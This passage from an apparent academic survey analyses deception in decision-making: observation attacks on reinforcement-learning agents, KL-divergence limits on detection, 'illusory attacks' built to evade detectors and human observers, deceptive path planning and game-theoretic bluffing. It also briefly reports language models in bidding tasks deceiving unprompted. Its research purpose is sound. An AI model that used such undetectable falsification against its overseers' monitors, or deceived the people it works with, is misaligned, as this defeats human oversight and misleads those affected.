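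Memory can remove the conflict. An operator who remembers just running a good machine knows that it must now be worn, whatever the gauge shows. By alternating between running and servicing the machine, this operator earns 52.6 even under attack. The example is unusually favourable because the machine wears out on a fixed schedule, and memory would help less if wear were random.

Russo and Proutiere describe the general situation as a POMDP, since a victim that cannot trust its observations does not know the state. In their MountainCar test, the adversary reduced the reward of an agent with memory by 16.8%. This supports their argument only weakly, because they trained only one agent with memory for each task.

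Zhang, Chen and colleagues demonstrate this more clearly on a small grid, where an adversary tells the agent that it is in a neighbouring square. The agent's policy is exactly optimal and uses no neural network that could process its input incorrectly, yet the adversary can make the agent walk into the same trap repeatedly. A policy with a memory of only eight states nearly eliminates the attack's effect.

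Their method for larger problems alternates between training an adversary to exploit the agent's current policy and training the agent to perform well despite that adversary. The version that did best under attack also gave the agent a memory and penalized it for reacting sharply to small changes in its observations. The table gives average scores without an attack, then the lowest average under any of six types of attack.

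| Simulated robot | Standard training | Smoothness penalty only | Adversary, memory and smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

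How much robust training lowers an agent's normal score depends on the method. On HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty alone cut the score by about half, while the combined method cut it by 13%. On Hopper, both robust agents scored slightly higher than the standard one even without an attack. But when Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised the smoothness penalty on Hopper to the largest value they tried, the agent's normal score fell to 1,436.

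The attacked scores in these 2021 results are not guarantees, because a stronger adversary might push them lower. Researchers are still working on how to train against attacks, for example in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

McMahan and colleagues explain that defence is harder than attack because a defender has to choose a policy knowing that the adversary will then find the best attack on it, whereas an adversary only has to respond to one fixed policy. They show that if the adversary can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Without observation attacks, the defender can efficiently compute the best defence that needs no memory.

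### Small changes and detectable changes

A victim that can't resist an attack may still be able to detect it and switch to a backup. Attackers therefore usually limit the size of each falsification, hoping it will go unnoticed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that this is the wrong limit because it ignores how the environment normally behaves. In the machine example, "good" is the closest reading to "worn", but anyone who knows how the machine wears would know that two "good" readings in a row are impossible.

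They measure detectability with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. If $P$ gives the probabilities of genuine signals and $Q$ those of falsified ones, the divergence from $Q$ to $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ measures how strongly outcome $x$ favours the genuine source, so the divergence is the average evidence per observation when the source is genuine.

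Suppose someone may have replaced a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.0204.$$

The tosses are independent, so a hundred of them have a divergence of 2.04.

The divergence limits how well any test can perform. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ the probability that the test misses a real falsification. Whatever test the victim uses,

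$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

To keep both errors to 5%, the left-hand side has to be 2.65. At 0.0204 per toss, this takes at least 130 tosses. Even the best test needs roughly twice as many.

When the divergence is zero, the left-hand side must also be zero, which happens only if $1-\beta=\alpha$. The test then raises the alarm equally often whether or not there is an attack.

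Russo and Proutiere consider a victim that monitors a process continuously and wants to know as soon as possible when an attack begins. Let $I$ be the average divergence per step, here with the falsified distribution first because the evidence accumulates while the attack is under way. If false alarms are on average $N$ steps apart, the delay before detection is at least about

$$\frac{\ln N}{I}$$

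for large $N$. For the biased coin, $I$ is 0.0201, so a monitor that allows one false alarm per thousand tosses needs about 340 tosses to notice the switch. Halving $I$ would double the delay.

In these attacks, the victim sees the true state and chooses an action, but the adversary replaces the action before it takes effect, so the victim is wrong about what it has just done. In a simulation of warehouse stock control, among attacks that did similar damage, the one with a limited divergence took roughly three times as long to detect as the one with a limit on the size of each change. The limited-divergence attack also acted at random, which generally makes an attack harder to detect.

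The same divergence is also used in work on agents that depart from a supervisor's reference policy.

### Attacks that look like normal operation

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to observations. Its adversary minimises the victim's reward while keeping the divergence between normal and falsified sequences of observations and actions below a chosen limit. A "perfect" illusory attack has zero divergence, so no statistical test of the victim's observations and actions can detect it.

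One of their perfect attacks works on CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The adversary replaces the true starting position with its mirror image, which is equally likely. It then runs a simulation that starts from the false position and responds correctly to each of the victim's actions. The victim sees itself balancing the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

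This attack only works if the victim has no independent reward signal that would reveal its failure. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that, after training, the victim judges its reward from the same observations that the adversary falsifies. They also assume that the adversary can simulate the environment accurately.

In their experiments, the victim had an automatic detector with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The table gives the victim's average reward and, in brackets, how often the detector raised the alarm. The conventional attack uses a learned adversary like that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

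| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Limited divergence | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Avoiding detection reduced the damage the adversary did only slightly on CartPole but a lot on Hopper, where the perfect attack removed less than a third of the victim's reward. On Pendulum, the perfect attack did more damage than the attack with limited divergence, even though the perfect attack had to keep its divergence at zero. This is probably because the experimenters let the perfect attack change each observation much more.

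The low detection rates for limited divergence are partly due to the experiment's design, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the limit in each task to this detector's sensitivity. In training, they also replaced the divergence with a simpler measure, the squared difference between each false observation and the one predicted from the previous observation and action. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged fewer attacked episodes than normal ones, so the attacked episodes may have looked unusually regular, which a different test could detect.

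They also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate students, who did not know the purpose of the study, first watched an introductory video of each system working normally. The students then watched 18 short clips of Pendulum and 24 of CartPole, and judged whether each showed the same system as the introductory video.

Participants marked 81% of clips with the conventional attack as different, and 83% of clips with another attack that limited only the size of the changes. They marked 32% of clips with illusory attacks and 34% of normal clips as different, a gap that was not statistically significant.

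With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Participants were also not very good at recognising normal behaviour, wrongly rejecting a third of the normal clips. The result does show that people notice some attacks much more readily than others, but the clips were short and the participants did not control the systems, so an experienced operator might do better.

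### Deception as a loss to the listener

An attack can be hard to detect without giving anyone a false belief, and an obvious one may succeed before anyone checks. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, therefore look at what happens to the target. In their model, a speaker sends messages to a listener, who updates a belief and then acts. They measure deception by the listener's regret:

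$$\text{regret}=\begin{pmatrix}\text{expected reward from acting}\\ \text{on the prior belief}\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}\text{expected reward from acting}\\ \text{after hearing the speaker}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The paper's formula reverses the two terms, which contradicts its explanation.) The "reward" can be the listener's success at a task, the accuracy of its beliefs or a mixture of the two.

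The accuracy measure does not depend on whether each statement is literally true. Suppose a buyer thinks a house has one bathroom when it has three. If the seller says it has two, the statement is false but moves the buyer's belief closer to the truth, so the seller is not deceptive. A true but selective description could make the buyer's belief less accurate and would then count as deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in conversations about buying a house, about nutrition and between colleagues. In all three settings, regret in belief accuracy matched people's ratings better than regret in task reward. For the house conversations, the correlation was 0.67 for belief accuracy and 0.34 for task reward. A combination of the two reached 0.70, but the researchers fitted its weights by regression, which gives it an advantage. The correlations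 for nutrition were much lower, with 0.37 for the combination, so the measure captures only part of what people mean by deception.

This definition also differs from the philosophical one in the first section. It ignores intention, so an honest speaker whose evidence happens to mislead counts as deceptive. The philosophical definition counts deliberately keeping a listener in a false belief as deception, but this causes no regret because the listener is no worse off than before.

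### One crude and one subtle attack

Huang and Zhu's stealthy attacks on learning agents suggest a simpler test, which is whether the falsification is consistent. Observations are falsified consistently when each true state always produces the same false reading.

Judging deception by consistency, detectability or belief leads to conflicting answers even in a very small example, which Franzmeyer and colleagues use to introduce their attacks. To restate it using the machine, suppose an operator receives a different machine each morning. It is good with probability 2/3 and worn with probability 1/3, and the operator trusts the gauge completely.

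A crude adversary swaps every reading, so a good machine always appears worn and a worn one always appears good. The operator is wrong about the machine's condition every day until the attack is detected. But the swap also makes "worn" appear on two days out of three instead of one in three. The divergence is 0.23 per day, so a test with error rates of 5% might detect the attack after as few as 12 days.

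A subtle adversary shows every worn machine as good, but shows a good machine as worn only half the time. "Good" then appears with probability $1/3+2/3\times 1/2=2/3$, the same as without an attack. The divergence is therefore zero, and the operator can never detect the attack from the readings. However, the falsification is inconsistent, because a good machine appears good on some days and worn on others. The operator is right on one day in three. With the rewards that Franzmeyer and colleagues chose, the operator earns 1 without an attack, 0 when the adversary swaps every reading, and 1/6 under the subtle attack.

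To apply the belief test, we can measure accuracy by the average probability that the operator assigns to the machine's true condition. Before the operator looks at the gauge, this average is $(2/3)^2+(1/3)^2\approx 0.56$. Both attacks lower it, so both count as deceptive.

| Attack | Consistent readings? | Statistically undetectable? | Average belief in the truth (0.56 before reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
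| Crude: swap every reading | Yes | No | 0 |
| Subtle: keep the usual frequencies | No | Yes | 0.33 |

Consistency is a poor guide to whether an attack is deceptive here. It helps an attacker against a victim that checks whether the same state gives different readings, but this operator never sees the true state, so can't check this. Detectability is more informative, although it mainly indicates how long an attack can continue. On the first morning, the crude attack deceives the operator just as surely as an undetectable one would.

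The belief test depends on what the operator expects. An operator who knew the subtle adversary's method would realise that a "worn" reading always means the machine is good, and that a "good" reading leaves good and worn equally likely. Their average belief in the truth would be $1/3\times 1+2/3\times 0.5=0.67$, which is higher than before they looked at the gauge. The same falsified readings would then count as altruistic, though their consistency and detectability would not change.

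The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the adversary disconnects the gauge and makes it show "good" at random on two days out of three. Nobody could detect this from the readings, and a trusting operator's average belief in the truth would be 0.56, the same as without any reading. The regret in accuracy is therefore zero, and the adversary counts as neutral by this measure. Compared with a working gauge, however, accuracy falls from 1 to 0.56.

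The task version of the test gives yet another result for the random gauge. An operator who ignored the gauge and always assumed that the machine was good would be right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for one who followed it. If each correct decision earns 1, the regret is 0.11, so the adversary is deceptive by this version. This may be the only version that applies to a trained network that turns each observation directly into an action, because such a network need not store an explicit belief whose accuracy could be measured.

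## Does deception need an objective fixed in advance?

The deceivers in the previous sections all have an objective before they start. Zhang and Zhu count this as a limitation and ask how one could deceive an agent "without a macro objective". Some game theorists have nearly the opposite complaint, that a deceiver should have an ordinary goal, such as protecting a building, and should deceive only when this serves the goal. To assess these complaints, we have to separate three things that researchers call a deceiver's objective.

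### A reward, a target policy and a deception score

The objective of the delivery drone secretly flying to the warehouse may be a reward, such as 10 for landing while the attackers are somewhere else. It may instead be to make the attackers adopt a particular policy, such as waiting at the hospital. Adversaries who poison rewards usually aim to make their target adopt a particular policy too. Or the drone's designers may have it balance flying time against a deception score, which measures how wrong the attackers' beliefs are.

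The three do not always occur together. Attackers who are certain that the drone is going to the hospital may still stay at home, so the drone gets a high deception score without changing what they do. Other attackers may wait at the hospital out of habit, so the drone earns its reward without misleading anyone.

Savas and colleagues use an exaggeration cost as a deception score, and Kim and colleagues' targeted deception adds a similar term to the agent's reward. Tunable deception costs are still in use, as in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026).

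Zhang and Zhu's complaint is mainly about rewards and target policies. The game theorists keep the reward and reject the score.

### Deceptive kernels

Zhang and Zhu's alternative is the deceptive kernel, which turns each observation $o$ into $o'=\mathrm{Kernel}(o)$. The kernel does not plan, and it takes no account of what the agent does. Zhang and Zhu compare it to sunglasses, although a kernel can also reverse what the agent sees or substitute something unrelated. If the agent's observations are normally correct with probability $p$, their three kernels work as follows:

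- The Prob kernel lets only a fraction $p_k$ of the correct observations through, so the agent observes correctly with probability $p\,p_k$.
- The Rand kernel ignores the real observation and picks one at random, so with two possible observations the agent observes correctly half the time.
- The Oppo kernel always gives a false observation.

In the Tiger problem, the kernels reduce the share of correct sounds from 85% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

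The Oppo kernel needs more information than its definition suggests, because making every sound false requires the tiger's location. If the kernel only reversed the sounds it received, it would also reverse the 15% that were wrong, and the agent would hear the tiger on the correct side 15% of the time.

How much can one false observation change a belief? Suppose the agent assigns probability $x$ to the true state. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the true state is $b'$ after a correct observation and $b''$ after a false one, where

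$$b'=\frac{px}{px+(1-p)(1-x)},\qquad b''=\frac{(1-p)x}{(1-p)x+p(1-x)}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{b'}{b''}=\frac{p\,\big[(1-p)x+p(1-x)\big]}{(1-p)\,\big[px+(1-p)(1-x)\big]}.$$

This ratio falls as $x$ rises, from a limit of $(p/(1-p))^2$ as $x$ approaches 0 to a value of 1 at $x=1$. With $p=0.85$, the upper limit is about 32, which Zhang and Zhu call "outstanding".

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the ratio comes close to 32 only when the agent is already almost sure of something false. If $x$ is 0.01, a correct sound raises the belief to 5.4% and a false one lowers it to 0.18%, so the agent is badly wrong either way. At the agent's starting belief of 0.5, the two results are 85% and 15%. Their ratio is only 5.7, but this difference decides which door the agent opens. (The factor of 32 does apply at every starting belief if one compares odds instead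 of probabilities.)

### The Tiger and RockSample experiments

The table gives Zhang and Zhu's results for 1,000 games of their milder Tiger problem (10 for the safe door, −20 for the tiger's door, −1 for each listen).

| | No kernel | Prob | Rand | Oppo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average discounted return | 4.42 | −2.91 | −7.61 | −19.50 |
| Games with the safe door opened | 895 | 623 | 488 | 0 |
| Games with the tiger's door opened | 105 | 376 | 479 | 999 |
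| Average number of listens | 1.33 | 1.42 | 5.20 | 1.28 |

Under Rand, the agent listened about four times as often as normal, and in 33 games it never opened a door. Zhang and Zhu explain that contradictory sounds keep returning its belief to 0.5, so it listens again. They assume that the agent stops once a pair of sounds agrees. The probability that it is still undecided after two sounds is then $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.255 normally and 0.5 under Rand.

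This explanation is incomplete. The same formula gives 0.48 for the Prob kernel, so the agent should have listened almost as often under Prob as under Rand, but it listened only 1.42 times. Zhang and Zhu trained the agent separately under each kernel, so it may have learned a different rule for when to stop.

The second problem, RockSample, involves a robot on a map with eight rocks, some good and some bad. The robot knows where the rocks are and can check each one from a distance, less reliably the further away it is. It earns a reward for sampling a good rock and pays a penalty for sampling a bad one. These are averages over 500 runs:

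| | No kernel | Prob | Rand | Oppo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return | 15.26 | 13.78 | 8.93 | 5.68 |
| Rocks sampled | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Checks | 4.37 | 4.50 | 5.74 | 5.57 |

Under Oppo, the robot sampled nothing and took nearly the fastest route to the exit, so it still earned a positive return, unlike the agent in the Tiger problem.

Zhang and Zhu also tried to trace mistakes to individual falsified observations. They counted a falsified observation as effective if the robot later sampled a bad rock or passed up a good one. 51% were effective under Prob, 76% under Rand and 98% under Oppo. These percentages leave out reports of a good rock that the robot never visited, which made up 1,621 of 2,784 observations under Oppo. Almost all the effective falsifications made the robot pass up a good rock. Only eight, all under Rand, came before it sampled a bad one.

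In a further test, the robot received a reward of 1 for each falsified observation, to represent the resources that deception uses. Under Rand, the robot collected these rewards by making 36 checks per run instead of 5.5, and its discounted return rose from 8.63 to 13.85. This is an odd way to penalize deception, because the resources a deceiver uses do not usually go to the target.

### What the target knows about the kernel

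The agent in the Tiger problem still assumes that sounds are correct 85% of the time. If it knew about the Oppo kernel, the kernel would help it. The sound always comes from the wrong side, so the agent could locate the tiger exactly by listening once, then open the door the sound came from. Its return would be $-1+0.95\times 10=8.5$, where 0.95 is the discount factor.

Under the Rand kernel, listening is useless, so the best an informed agent can do is open a door at once, for an expected return of $0.5\times 10-0.5\times 20=-5$. Under the Prob kernel, its best plan is to listen until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other.

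| Kernel | Return of the trusting agent | Best return for an agent that knows the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 5.4 |
| Prob | −2.91 | −2.8 |
| Rand | −7.61 | −5.0 |
| Oppo | −19.50 | 8.5 |

The kernels therefore do harm in different ways, although Zhang and Zhu describe them as different "degrees" of one kernel. Prob mainly destroys information, and telling the agent about it would improve the return by only about 0.1. Oppo destroys no information, and its whole effect depends on the agent's false model of its own hearing. Rand destroys some information, and its effect also depends partly on that false model.

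The agent could also have discovered the trick. It trained for 4,500 rounds under Oppo and still opened the wrong door in 999 of 1,000 games. An agent that compared its beliefs with what it found behind the doors would have detected a mismatch within a few games.

### Choosing a kernel

A deceiver needs an objective to choose among these kernels. Oppo does the most damage to a trusting agent and Rand does the most to an informed one, but a deceiver who wanted to delay the agent would choose Rand in both experiments. Zhang and Zhu judge the kernels by how much reward the agent loses. They also suggest improving the kernel's "efficiency and targeting ability", which makes sense only if the deceiver has an aim.

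*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) gives essentially the same device an explicit objective. In its example, an intruding robot navigates by the colours of six beacons. Before the robot sets out, the defender may swap some of the colours to lead it to a guard tower. Each change has a cost, and the defender looks for the changes within its budget that make the robot most likely to reach the tower.

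The defender can easily compute this probability for any given set of changes. The robot follows a fixed controller that selects actions from its latest observation and a small memory, so the robot and its surroundings together form a process with known transition probabilities. Finding the best set of changes is harder. Rahmani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Suppose the budget is 10, and three changes would add 15, 10 and 10 percentage points to the probability at costs of 7, 5 and 5. The defender should choose the last two, which together add 20 points, over the first, which adds only 15 and leaves too little budget for another change.

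The robot in Rahmani and colleagues' work need not hold any explicit belief, so success means that it arrives at the tower. The defender has to know the robot's controller, and the robot must not change it. Zhang and Zhu's formulation, by contrast, includes a belief but no further objective.

If nobody had any aim, a kernel would just be a faulty sensor. Zhang and Zhu come close to counting this as deception when they describe ordinary noise as "innate deception" by the environment. But the definition they quote requires intention, which a faulty sensor lacks. Their kernels meet the definition only because someone installs them to create false beliefs, which is itself an objective, though a narrow one. The experiments show that one can measure the effects of falsified observations without first deciding what the deceiver hopes to gain.

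### Purposeful deception

In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) want deception to follow from a deceiver's ordinary goal. They criticise existing planners for maximising a substitute measure of deception at the expense of performance, which leads to "deception for the sake of deception". Their example is *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022), which plans behaviour that manipulates an adversary's predictions.

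In their own game, a defender knows which of several assets is the real one, and an attacker does not. At each step, the attacker moves along a graph while the defender adds one unit of protection to an asset, and the attacker sees which asset receives it. The defender earns 1 for each unit it adds to the real asset before the attacker reaches any asset, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. The attacker tries to make the defender earn as little as possible. A defender that protected only the real asset would reveal which one it is, so it may do better by adding some units to a decoy.

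Pan and colleagues look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as Carroll and Grosu did for honeypots. Because this game has many moves, each party's strategy must be a best reply at every stage, given what it believes at that point. If the defender protects asset $v$ with probability $\tau^\theta(v)$ when $\theta$ is the real asset, Bayes' rule gives the attacker's new belief after seeing $v$:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\tau^\theta(v)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,\tau^{\theta'}(v)}.$$

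The attacker therefore knows how often the defender bluffs, but not whether it is bluffing now.

The worked example uses a four-by-four grid with two assets. At the start, the attacker believes that asset A is real with probability 0.2 and asset B with probability 0.8. In equilibrium, the defender's first unit goes to A with probability 0.71 if A is real and 0.16 if B is real. If the attacker sees a unit go to A, its belief in A rises to

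$$\frac{0.2\times 0.71}{0.2\times 0.71+0.8\times 0.16}\approx 0.53.$$

On the route that Pan and colleagues trace, the defender then keeps adding units to A whichever asset is real. These units tell the attacker nothing new, so its belief stays at 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B until it has to choose a direction. If it goes to A, the defender's payoff is −19 if A is real and 1 if B is real. If it goes to B, the payoff is 4 if A is real and −25 if B is. The expected payoffs are

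$$0.53\times(-19)+0.47\times 1\approx-9.6,\qquad 0.53\times 4+0.47\times(-25)\approx-9.6.$$

The attacker is indifferent between A and B when its belief in A is 0.53, which is the best situation for the defender at this point. If the belief were 0.8, the attacker would go to A and the defender would expect −15. If it were 0.2, the attacker would go to B and the defender would expect −19.2. The value 0.53 depends on the payoffs. A planner that maximised the attacker's error would instead try to push the belief further from the truth, and one that maximised uncertainty would aim for exactly 0.5.

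The attacker's beliefs depend on the defender's strategy, as in the one-sided network games. Pan and colleagues handle this dependence by treating the product of belief and action probability as a single variable. This turns the whole game into a linear program, although the program's size can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The defender's expected payoff in equilibrium is −16.68. It would be −20.6 if everyone knew which asset was real, so Pan and colleagues report a 19% improvement and attribute it to manipulating the attacker's belief. But most of the improvement comes from simply hiding which asset is real. Suppose the defender always protects B, whichever asset is real. The attacker learns nothing and does best by going straight to B, which is four steps away. The defender's expected payoff is then $0.8\times(4-25)+0.2\times 0=-16.8$. Concealment alone therefore accounts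 for 3.8 of the 3.92 points gained, and bluffing adds only 0.12. Bluffing might add more in other games, but this example is weak evidence for its value.

Pan and colleagues also let one party change its strategy while the other kept to the equilibrium. An honest defender, who put every unit on the real asset, still got −16.68. Honesty lowers the defender's payoff, to −20.6, only if the attacker notices it and responds.

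### Deceptive path planning as a game

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, study the reverse case, in which the moving party has the secret. An attacker travels to one of two goals while a defender watches and divides protection between the goals. The defender adds one unit of protection for each unit of travel time and cannot reassign it later. The attacker wants its true goal to have as little protection as possible when it arrives.

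The defender's equilibrium strategy is surprisingly simple. Call the goal that seemed likelier at the start goal 1, and let $c_t$ be the closest the attacker has come to it by time $t$. After a move of length $w$, the defender protects goal 1 with probability

$$\frac{c_{t-1}-c_t}{w}$$

and otherwise protects goal 2. The defender thus responds only to new progress towards goal 1. By the time the attacker arrives at goal 1, all this progress adds up to the original distance, whichever route it took. If the distance was 15, the attacker expects to find 15 units there. A detour gains it nothing, but costs it nothing either.

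An attacker bound for goal 2 can gain by first approaching goal 1, but only if attackers bound for goal 1 sometimes take the same route. Suppose the defender initially assigns probability 0.6 to goal 1 and 0.4 to goal 2. In equilibrium, an attacker bound for goal 1 stays on the shared route with probability $0.4/0.6=2/3$ and otherwise leaves it early. The probability that an attacker is bound for goal 1 and stays on the shared route is then $0.6\times 2/3=0.4$, the same as the probability that it is bound for goal 2 and does so. A defender who sees the attacker stay on the shared route therefore assigns probability 0.5 to each goal and is indifferent between protecting them.

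Whether deception occurs in this game depends on the map. From some starting points, the equilibrium route is the shortest path because misleading the defender would gain nothing. A planner with a deception score might still take a detour from those points.

Rostobaya and colleagues compared the equilibrium attacker with attackers that used exaggeration or ambiguity scores, on 200 random maps for each density of obstacles, up to 40% of the grid. Against the equilibrium defender, both kinds of score-based attacker did worse than the equilibrium attacker, though ambiguity did better than exaggeration. Neither could have outperformed the equilibrium attacker, because an equilibrium strategy is by definition a best reply to that defender. The results therefore show how much worse the score-based attackers do against this defender, but not how they would do against one that is easier to deceive.

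They also tested a defender that used a standard model of inference and did not allow for deception. On one map, its expected payoff was 11, compared with 11.4 for the equilibrium defender, and on open ground the two did equally well. But its opponent was the equilibrium attacker, which does not try to exploit a naive defender. An attacker that knew the defender's model might have done much better.

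### Is equilibrium play deceptive?

In both games, the target knows the deceiver's strategy and draws the right conclusions from it, so its beliefs are correct on average. In the asset game, the attacker's belief in A rises from 0.2 to 0.53 if the first unit goes to A, and falls to 0.08 if it goes to B. The new beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average exactly 0.2.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, do not count such play as deceptive. They regard randomising as only a form of unpredictability, so even a player who uses the best announced random strategy deceives no one. They define a "deception bonus" as the extra payoff, beyond what that strategy earns, that a player can get by exploiting an opponent who expects future moves to resemble past ones. They compare the deceiver to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone bets against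 him.

One of their examples resembles a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 from the deceiver if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, but can also sit out for a tiny reward. If the deceiver announces that it will toss a fair coin, the opponent sits out and the deceiver earns nothing. If the deceiver instead alternates between tails and heads, the opponent never notices the pattern, because it looks only at how many times the deceiver has played each so far. It sits out when the totals are equal, but when tails is one ahead, it expects tails and loses because the deceiver plays heads. The deceiver therefore wins 1 about every other round.

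This deceiver maximises its ordinary payoff against an opponent with a false model. It has no deception score and no policy that it wants for its own sake. Deception can therefore serve an ordinary goal outside a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the bonus exists only because the parties are not in one.

A game can reach an equilibrium without the target understanding it. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) describes a "deceptive Nash equilibrium" between two players who learn by making small random changes to their actions. The deceiver correlates its changes with the target's, so the target mistakes some of the deceiver's effect on the target's costs for the effect of its own actions. The players may settle at a stable point, but the target has to remain unaware of what the deceiver is doing.

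### Can a deception score still help?

A deceiver that knows exactly how the target will respond, and can find the plan that maximizes its reward, gains nothing from adding a deception score, because no change to that plan can raise the reward. A score can therefore help only if the deceiver's model of the target is wrong or the best plan is too hard to find, and both are common. The linear program for the asset game quickly becomes very large, and Rostobaya and colleagues' method is limited to two goals and moves that always succeed.

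A better score might measure what a belief will make the target do. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, consider an observer that can place an obstacle in the agent's path. Suppose blocking the north bridge would delay a drone bound for the hospital by six steps, and blocking the south bridge would delay one bound for the warehouse by four. Neither obstacle would delay a drone bound for the other destination. An observer that gives the hospital a probability of $b$ blocks the north bridge if $6b>4(1-b)$, that is, if $b$ is above 0.4. A drone bound for the warehouse gains nothing by raising $b$ from 0.5 to 0.9, because the observer blocks the north bridge either way, but an ordinary exaggeration score would still reward it for doing so.

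Suttle and colleagues therefore score each position by the delay that the observer's likely choice would cause. They compared these scores with Savas and colleagues' exaggeration and ambiguity scores on two maps. Each map had a period when the observer's choice depended heavily on the agent's movements. The new scores usually did best if the observer acted then, but the ordinary ambiguity score overtook them towards the end of this period on the second map. On the first map, the older scores did better when the observer acted outside this period. Two hand-made maps are too few to show which kind of score is generally better.

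*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some evidence from language models that bid against each other for contracts or similar prizes. The models often deceived even when their instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission made them deceive more but did not help them win. In bidding over several rounds, one group of strong models won 80% of the time without permission and 66% with it. These results agree with Pan and colleagues' warning about needless deception, but permission in an instruction differs from a score that a planner maximises.

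### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies gives the rival approaches the same task, the same information and the same range of targets. The path-planning game would be a good setting because its equilibrium is known and the usual deception scores already apply to it. One could compare four attackers:

- one that follows the equilibrium strategy,
- one that maximises its ordinary reward using an estimated model of the defender,
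- the same planner with a deception score added, and
- one that visits a decoy at random, as the closest equivalent to a kernel without an objective.

The defenders should include some people, a program that trusts a fixed model and one that plays the equilibrium strategy. Others should be able to adapt. Cao and colleagues study an observer that learns over repeated journeys, and the target in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) looks for anomalies in the other party's behaviour. The experimenters would tune the deception score on one set of maps and test it on another. They would record the attacker's reward separately from the accuracy of the defender's beliefs.

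If adding the score increased the attacker's ordinary reward on new maps, the score would be a useful shortcut. If it helped only against the trusting defender, its value would depend on how gullible the target is. The results would support Pan and colleagues' position if the score mostly made the defender's beliefs worse without increasing the attacker's reward, and Zhang and Zhu's if the random decoy did about as well as the planned ones.

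## Is a known, fully observed decision process enough?

Savas and colleagues' delivery drone has the street map, can always observe its own position, and faces an observer whose way of reasoning never changes. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) criticise such planners for assuming that the agent sees the whole state and has a perfect model of its surroundings. They use reinforcement learning to train a more general policy instead.

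### The case for the simple model

Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can compute the best policy and tell how close the computed answer is to it. Each pass of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, 44 passes leave less than 1% of the initial error. Other guarantees also depend on a known model. Kim and colleagues can limit in advance how much reward a deceptive agent gives up, and Savas and colleagues' linear program finds the best policy for its observer.

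A known, fully observed decision process can still model an observer whose beliefs change. Ornik and Topcu restored the Markov property by adding the observer's belief to the state, and the same step works for anything else that affects what happens next, such as the observer's memory. But if the observer learns with a neural network, the state has to include every weight in that network, which makes the state space far too large for value iteration.

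The simple model may still be enough when the agent meets an observer only once and knows that observer's habits. For example, a drone that flies past strangers once doesn't need to account for what they learn from it.

### Observers that learn from earlier journeys

In the earlier example, the drone turns left to suggest that it is going to the hospital when it is really going to the warehouse. Suppose it flies to each place equally often, and the attackers find out afterwards where it went. They expect a left turn on 90% of hospital flights and 20% of warehouse flights, the latter because two of ten earlier warehouse flights turned left. A left turn therefore makes them 82% sure that the drone is going to the hospital.

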